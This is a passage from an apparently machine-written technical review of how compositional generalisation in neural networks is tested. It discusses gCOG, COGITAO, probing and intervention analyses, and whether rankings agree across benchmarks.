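| Strong | Parts in positions they never had in training | COGITAO's three-step tasks, which fill a slot that was always empty in training |

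Vegner and colleagues conjecture that a learner with only weak systematicity can't be productive, because a longer sentence always puts at least one word in a new position. The gCOG results fit this conjecture. The best network correctly answered 65.7% of withheld trees of a familiar size, but no network beat chance on deeper trees.

Even a pass on a well-designed test doesn't settle the philosophers' dispute. Fodor and Pylyshyn would infer that the network has systematic representations. If someone showed that it passed without such representations, that would count against their argument. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out whether it has them.

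### Evidence from inside a network

Ito and colleagues looked inside their gCOG networks to find out why those with cross-attention performed better on crowded grids. They used 800 trials with 40 to 50 distractors each.

1. They calculated how similar each pair of stimuli was, which gives a table of 800 × 800 similarities.
2. They made the same kind of table from each network's activity in the layer just before the output.
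3. They rotated one table to fit the other as closely as possible and measured the remaining distance. A small distance means that similar grids produce similar activity, so the layer has kept information about the grid.
4. They compared this distance with the one they got before training, because designs differ even when untrained.

The two networks with cross-attention kept the most information about the stimulus, and the recurrent networks kept the least. Ito and colleagues found a similar trend when they compared the networks' activity with the correct answers.

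This supports the plausible explanation that the weaker networks lost track of the grid, but it is a correlation across six designs. The match with the correct answers is also unsurprising, since this layer feeds the output and the better networks gave more correct answers. The trials used single operators, so the analysis can't show whether any network recombines them.

Redhardt and colleagues came closer to answering that question. They trained a linear decoder, a simple formula that reads information from a network's activity, to identify which weight matrices made up each task. On withheld tasks, its R² was 0.90 to 0.99, depending on how they described the task to the network. The most informative case used only example inputs and outputs as the description. A decoder that read the description directly scored −0.23, worse than always guessing the average, but one that read the network's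 third layer scored 0.90, so the network had inferred the matrices from the examples.

But a network may contain such information without using it. Vegner and colleagues cite a transformer that failed on new combinations even though its activity also revealed the hidden parts of each task.

A stronger test is to change the network's internal state and check whether its answer changes as the rule predicts. In the worked suite, an experimenter could record a network's activity during "same colour And same shape" and "same colour Or same shape", then copy the activity that seems to encode "Or" into the "And" run. If the network has a reusable code for the connective, its answer should change from "no" to "yes" when exactly one feature matches and stay the same on all other trials. The copied activity should also have the same effect with pairs of tests that the network never trained on. Vegner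 and colleagues describe similar work on language models, in which researchers extracted components called function vectors and reused them in other contexts with predictable results.

### "It failed, so the architecture cannot"

Ito and colleagues write that their results suggest "fundamental limitations of existing architectures", and that they know of no mechanism in modern transformers that would allow generalisation to deeper trees. Their evidence comes from transformers with at most four layers, trained on trees of depth 1 and 3.

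Developmental psychologists have long argued about similar inferences. A baby who doesn't search for a hidden toy may not know that it still exists, or may be distracted or uninterested. Vegner and colleagues note that a network might likewise have systematic representations that a later part of the system fails to use.

Changing only the training set can turn a failure into a success. In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to follow instructions in a simulated room. In one experiment, the room contained two objects, and the agent was told to find either a named object, such as a box, or something that was not a box. It practised finding every object but practised negation with only some of the object names, and was tested on negation with the rest. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

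| Words negated in training | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on other words |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 40 | 97% | 60% |
| 100 | 91% | 78% |

Hill and colleagues used the same architecture each time. They suspect that, with few words, the agent learned "not a box" as a name for the other training objects, which would explain why it often went to the object it should have avoided. If they had stopped at six words, they might have concluded that the architecture couldn't learn negation.

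An experimenter who wants to blame the design has to rule out at least four other explanations:

| Other explanation | Example | How to exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few combinations in training | The negation experiment | Add tasks, as well as trials, and check that the failure remains |
| Too small a network | Redhardt and colleagues' larger networks did better | Train several sizes, all with high ID accuracy |
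| Output format | COGS, in a revised version | Ask for the same answer in another form |
| Training settings | COGS, where training without early stopping raised accuracy from 35% to 65% | Vary the training length, position codes and seeds |

A larger task suite doesn't necessarily require training on nearly all of its tasks. In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026), researchers chose 16 of 64 tasks that preserved the relevant pairs of components. Robots trained on those 16 succeeded on 78.2% of unfamiliar tasks, while training on all 64 gave an overall success rate of 78.6%. Robots trained on small sets that included every component but too few pairs performed poorly.

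ReCOGS is a revision of COGS that keeps the meaning of every logical formula but removes irrelevant symbols and changes how variables are numbered. Vegner and colleagues report that the same models did much better on new sentence structures after these changes. Some of the original failure therefore came from the output format of COGS.

By this standard, the case against the COGITAO networks is fairly strong but incomplete. Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues varied the number of examples, training length and model size, but never used more than three transformations per experiment. Ito and colleagues likewise varied their gCOG networks but always trained them on at most one level of nesting. Adding trees of depth 5 to the training data and testing on depth 7 would show whether the networks need examples of nesting before they can handle deeper nesting.

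No finite set of experiments can show that a design could never succeed, but a proof can. Lippl and Stachenfeld proved that kernel models cannot match colours on withheld pairs. Proofs can also rule out a supposed limit. Redhardt and colleagues proved that an ordinary network of modest size can represent all the tasks in their family, so if such a network fails on them, the likely cause is the data or the training.

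### "It failed on something simple, so it will fail on real tasks"

Ito and colleagues argue that networks that can't generalise with simple tokens are unlikely to manage the same task with images or natural language. Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues similarly hypothesise that models that fail to compose on COGITAO's clean grids are unlikely to succeed in real-world vision. The reasoning is that a real scene contains the same compositional problem plus clutter, noise and difficult perception, so a model that can't solve the simpler version won't solve the harder one.

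This assumes that realism only makes a task harder. Hill and colleagues found that it can also help a network learn to generalise. They built a similar task in a flat grid world and in a 3D room. The agent learned to pick up ten objects but practised putting only three of them on a bed, and the test was to put the other seven there. They trained five agents in each condition:

| Environment | Training accuracy | Accuracy on the other seven objects |
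|---|---|---|
| Grid seen whole, from above | 99% | 40% |
| Grid with a view that moves with the agent | 93% | 60% |
| 3D room, seen through the agent's eyes | 99% | 63% |

In another experiment, the instruction named an object by a new combination of colour and shape. A network that saw one still picture chose the right object 80% of the time, while an agent that had nearly the same architecture but could walk around the room did so 100% of the time. Hill and colleagues attribute the difference to a natural form of data augmentation, since the agent sees each object from many angles. They conclude that experiments with simplified stimuli can miss abilities that appear in richer settings.

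The gCOG and COGITAO researchers can reply in several ways. Most of the gain on the putting task came from moving the viewpoint, which left the grid world almost as simple as before. On colour and shape, agents scored 97% in the 3D room and 91% in the grid world, a difference that could easily be chance with five agents per condition. Hill and colleagues' tests also mostly pair a familiar word with a familiar object, like gCOG's easiest compositional split, on which all six networks scored above 78%. The tests include no counterpart to gCOG's nested conditions, so they don't show that richer input would help there. Hill and colleagues also acknowledge that their "realistic" room is a simulation.

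Failure on a simple task is stronger evidence that a particular trained network will fail on real tasks than that its architecture will. Adding clutter to the input is unlikely to help a network that has already failed to learn a rule, but the same architecture might learn the rule if it were trained on richer input from the start.

Both suites allow a direct test of this. gCOG can produce images and natural-language instructions, although Ito and colleagues used only tokens, and COGITAO can render its grids as images or as sequences of frames and actions. An experimenter could train several designs on each version of the same split. Any design that failed with tokens but succeeded with images would be a counterexample.

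### "It passed this suite, so it has the general ability"

If two suites measure the same ability, they should largely agree on which networks are better. Kaiser Sun, Adina Williams and Dieuwke Hupkes tested this in *The Validity of Evaluation Results* by training six types of model on each of 18 splits of four text datasets. The models were two recurrent networks, a transformer, the pretrained models T5 and BART, and a model with a built-in parser. Two of the datasets, SCAN and COGS, are generated by programs. The other two, GeoQuery and Spider, contain questions written by people, which the model has to translate into database queries.

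They measured agreement with a method from Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*. For each pair of splits, they calculated Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs of models in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs of models}}$$

Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones give about 0 and opposite ones give −1. Six models form 15 pairs, so τ can be translated into the number of pairs in the same order:

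| Splits compared | Average τ | Model pairs in the same order, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| A split with itself, using different seeds | 0.76 | 13.2 |
| Two splits of human-written data | 0.54 | 11.6 |
| Two splits of generated data | 0.22 | 9.2 |
| One of each | 0.19 | 8.9 |
| Length splits of different datasets | 0.16 | 8.7 |
| All 153 pairs of splits | 0.22 | 9.2 |
| Unrelated rankings | 0 | 7.5 |

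Sun and colleagues counted agreement as high if τ was above 0.7, about 90% of what a split achieved with itself. Only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits met this threshold. For example, T5 and BART scored similarly on COGS's test of new combinations (83% and 79%), but on SCAN's "jump" test T5 got 95% and BART got 0.4%.

Sharing a definition of compositional generalisation did little to make splits rank models alike. Agreement between rankings was 0.38 for splits of the same dataset made by different methods, and 0.32 for splits of different datasets made by the same method. Replacing words with invented strings also changed the rankings, with a τ as low as 0.23 between the original and altered versions of one SCAN split.

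The study has limits that make the exact figures uncertain:

- **Few models.** With six models, swapping the order of one pair changes τ by 0.13. Unrelated rankings of six models would exceed 0.7 about 2.8% of the time, which would give about four of the 153 pairs. The ten that Sun and colleagues found are more than that, but not by much.
- **Very low scores.** On five of SCAN's eight splits, the models averaged under 9%, and the order of models that nearly all fail means little. Sun and colleagues did check for this and found no relation between average score and agreement (r = 0.026).
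- **Few datasets.** SCAN supplies eight of the ten generated splits, so the low agreement among generated data may mostly reflect SCAN. The two human-written datasets also share a task, which could explain why they agree better.
- **Group averages.** There are 28, 45 and 80 pairs in the human-written, generated and mixed groups, so their averages imply 0.26 overall and not 0.22. The figures would fit if the first two averages include each split's agreement with itself. In that case, agreement would be about 0.48 between different human-written splits and only 0.10 between different generated ones.

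The models are also old, and all four datasets are text, so the study doesn't measure how well COG, gCOG, iWISDM and COGITAO agree.

Generated tests can rank models much as human-written ones do. Liu and colleagues compared 20 ways of building question-answering models on 32 benchmarks. The human-written benchmarks mostly gave similar rankings, with τ between 0.69 and 0.94. Some generated benchmarks, including one that contained no natural language, also gave similar rankings if they required skills that were useful on the human-written ones, but generated tests from the bAbI suite did not.

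*Benchmark^2* (2026) reports τ between about 0.62 and 0.99 for pairs of mathematics benchmarks for language models. High agreement can be misleading, because a model that is better at everything scores higher on every test. A valid test should also agree less with tests of different abilities than with tests of the same ability.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, used 53 models and 56 benchmarks to test whether benchmarks for the same ability rank models more similarly than benchmarks for different abilities. Often, a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark agreed as closely as two benchmarks for the same ability. A shared answer format, such as multiple choice, predicted agreement better than a shared ability did. The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024, so the models' age alone doesn't explain the problem.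 The study didn't cover compositional generalisation.

Sun and colleagues' results show signs of the same problem. Some of their ten high values pair a random split with a compositional one. For example, the value for GeoQuery's random split and Spider's split by question template is 0.84. This suggests that much of the agreement came from the models' general skill at writing database queries.

To argue that a suite measures a general ability, an experimenter could train 20 designs on two suites with different stimuli and answer formats. Scores on withheld tasks should agree more between the two suites than with the in-distribution (ID) scores. With 20 designs there are 190 pairs, and the standard deviation of τ due to chance falls from 0.36 to 0.16.

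### What "out-of-distribution" leaves out

A withheld task is out-of-distribution only relative to the tasks the experimenter chose for training. It comes from the same generator, so its instruction is clear and uses known operators, each with one fixed meaning. A network can therefore pass every split of a suite without facing a new operator or an ambiguous rule.

In ordinary language, some words contribute the same meaning wherever they appear, while the contribution of others depends on context. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves allowed for words such as "good", whose contribution depends on the noun beside it, since a good knife and a good book are good in different ways. A suite whose operators always do the same thing can't test how a network handles this dependence on context.

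The worked suite could introduce a new operator at test time. None of its 32 tasks requires judging whether exactly one feature matches, so an experimenter could define a connective, "blick", as "one or the other but not both" and ask about "same colour blick same shape". The network has to understand the definition, so this works for a model that already understands English. A network trained on task codes could not work out what the new code meant.

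Ambiguous questions are harder to score. "Same colour And same shape Or different colour" has two readings, depending on where the brackets go. Both give the same answer if the colours match, but if the colours differ, one gives "yes" and the other gives "no". A generator that stores only one correct answer would then mark a reasonable reading as wrong, so the experimenter would need to accept either answer or reward a model for asking which reading the user meant.

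### The strongest claim for each result

These claims assume that the experimenter has already dealt with shortcuts, repeated functions and uneven coverage:

| Result | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| High score on withheld tasks | This network can perform new combinations of this generator's operators, at the sizes tested |
| High score, and changes to internal codes alter the answers as predicted | The network also uses reusable internal parts on these tasks |
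| High ID score, low score on withheld tasks | This design did not learn the general rule from this training set with these settings |
| The same failure with more tasks, larger networks, other output formats and other training settings | The design is unlikely to learn the rule from training data of this kind |
| Failure with tokens and with images, after separate training on each | The failure doesn't depend on the form of the stimulus |
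| High scores on several suites, which agree with each other more than with tests of other abilities | The network has an ability that extends beyond one generator |
| High score by a pretrained model | The model can carry out these tasks, whether or not the combinations are new to it |
| A proof that a class of models can't represent the rule | No model in that class can succeed, however much data it gets |
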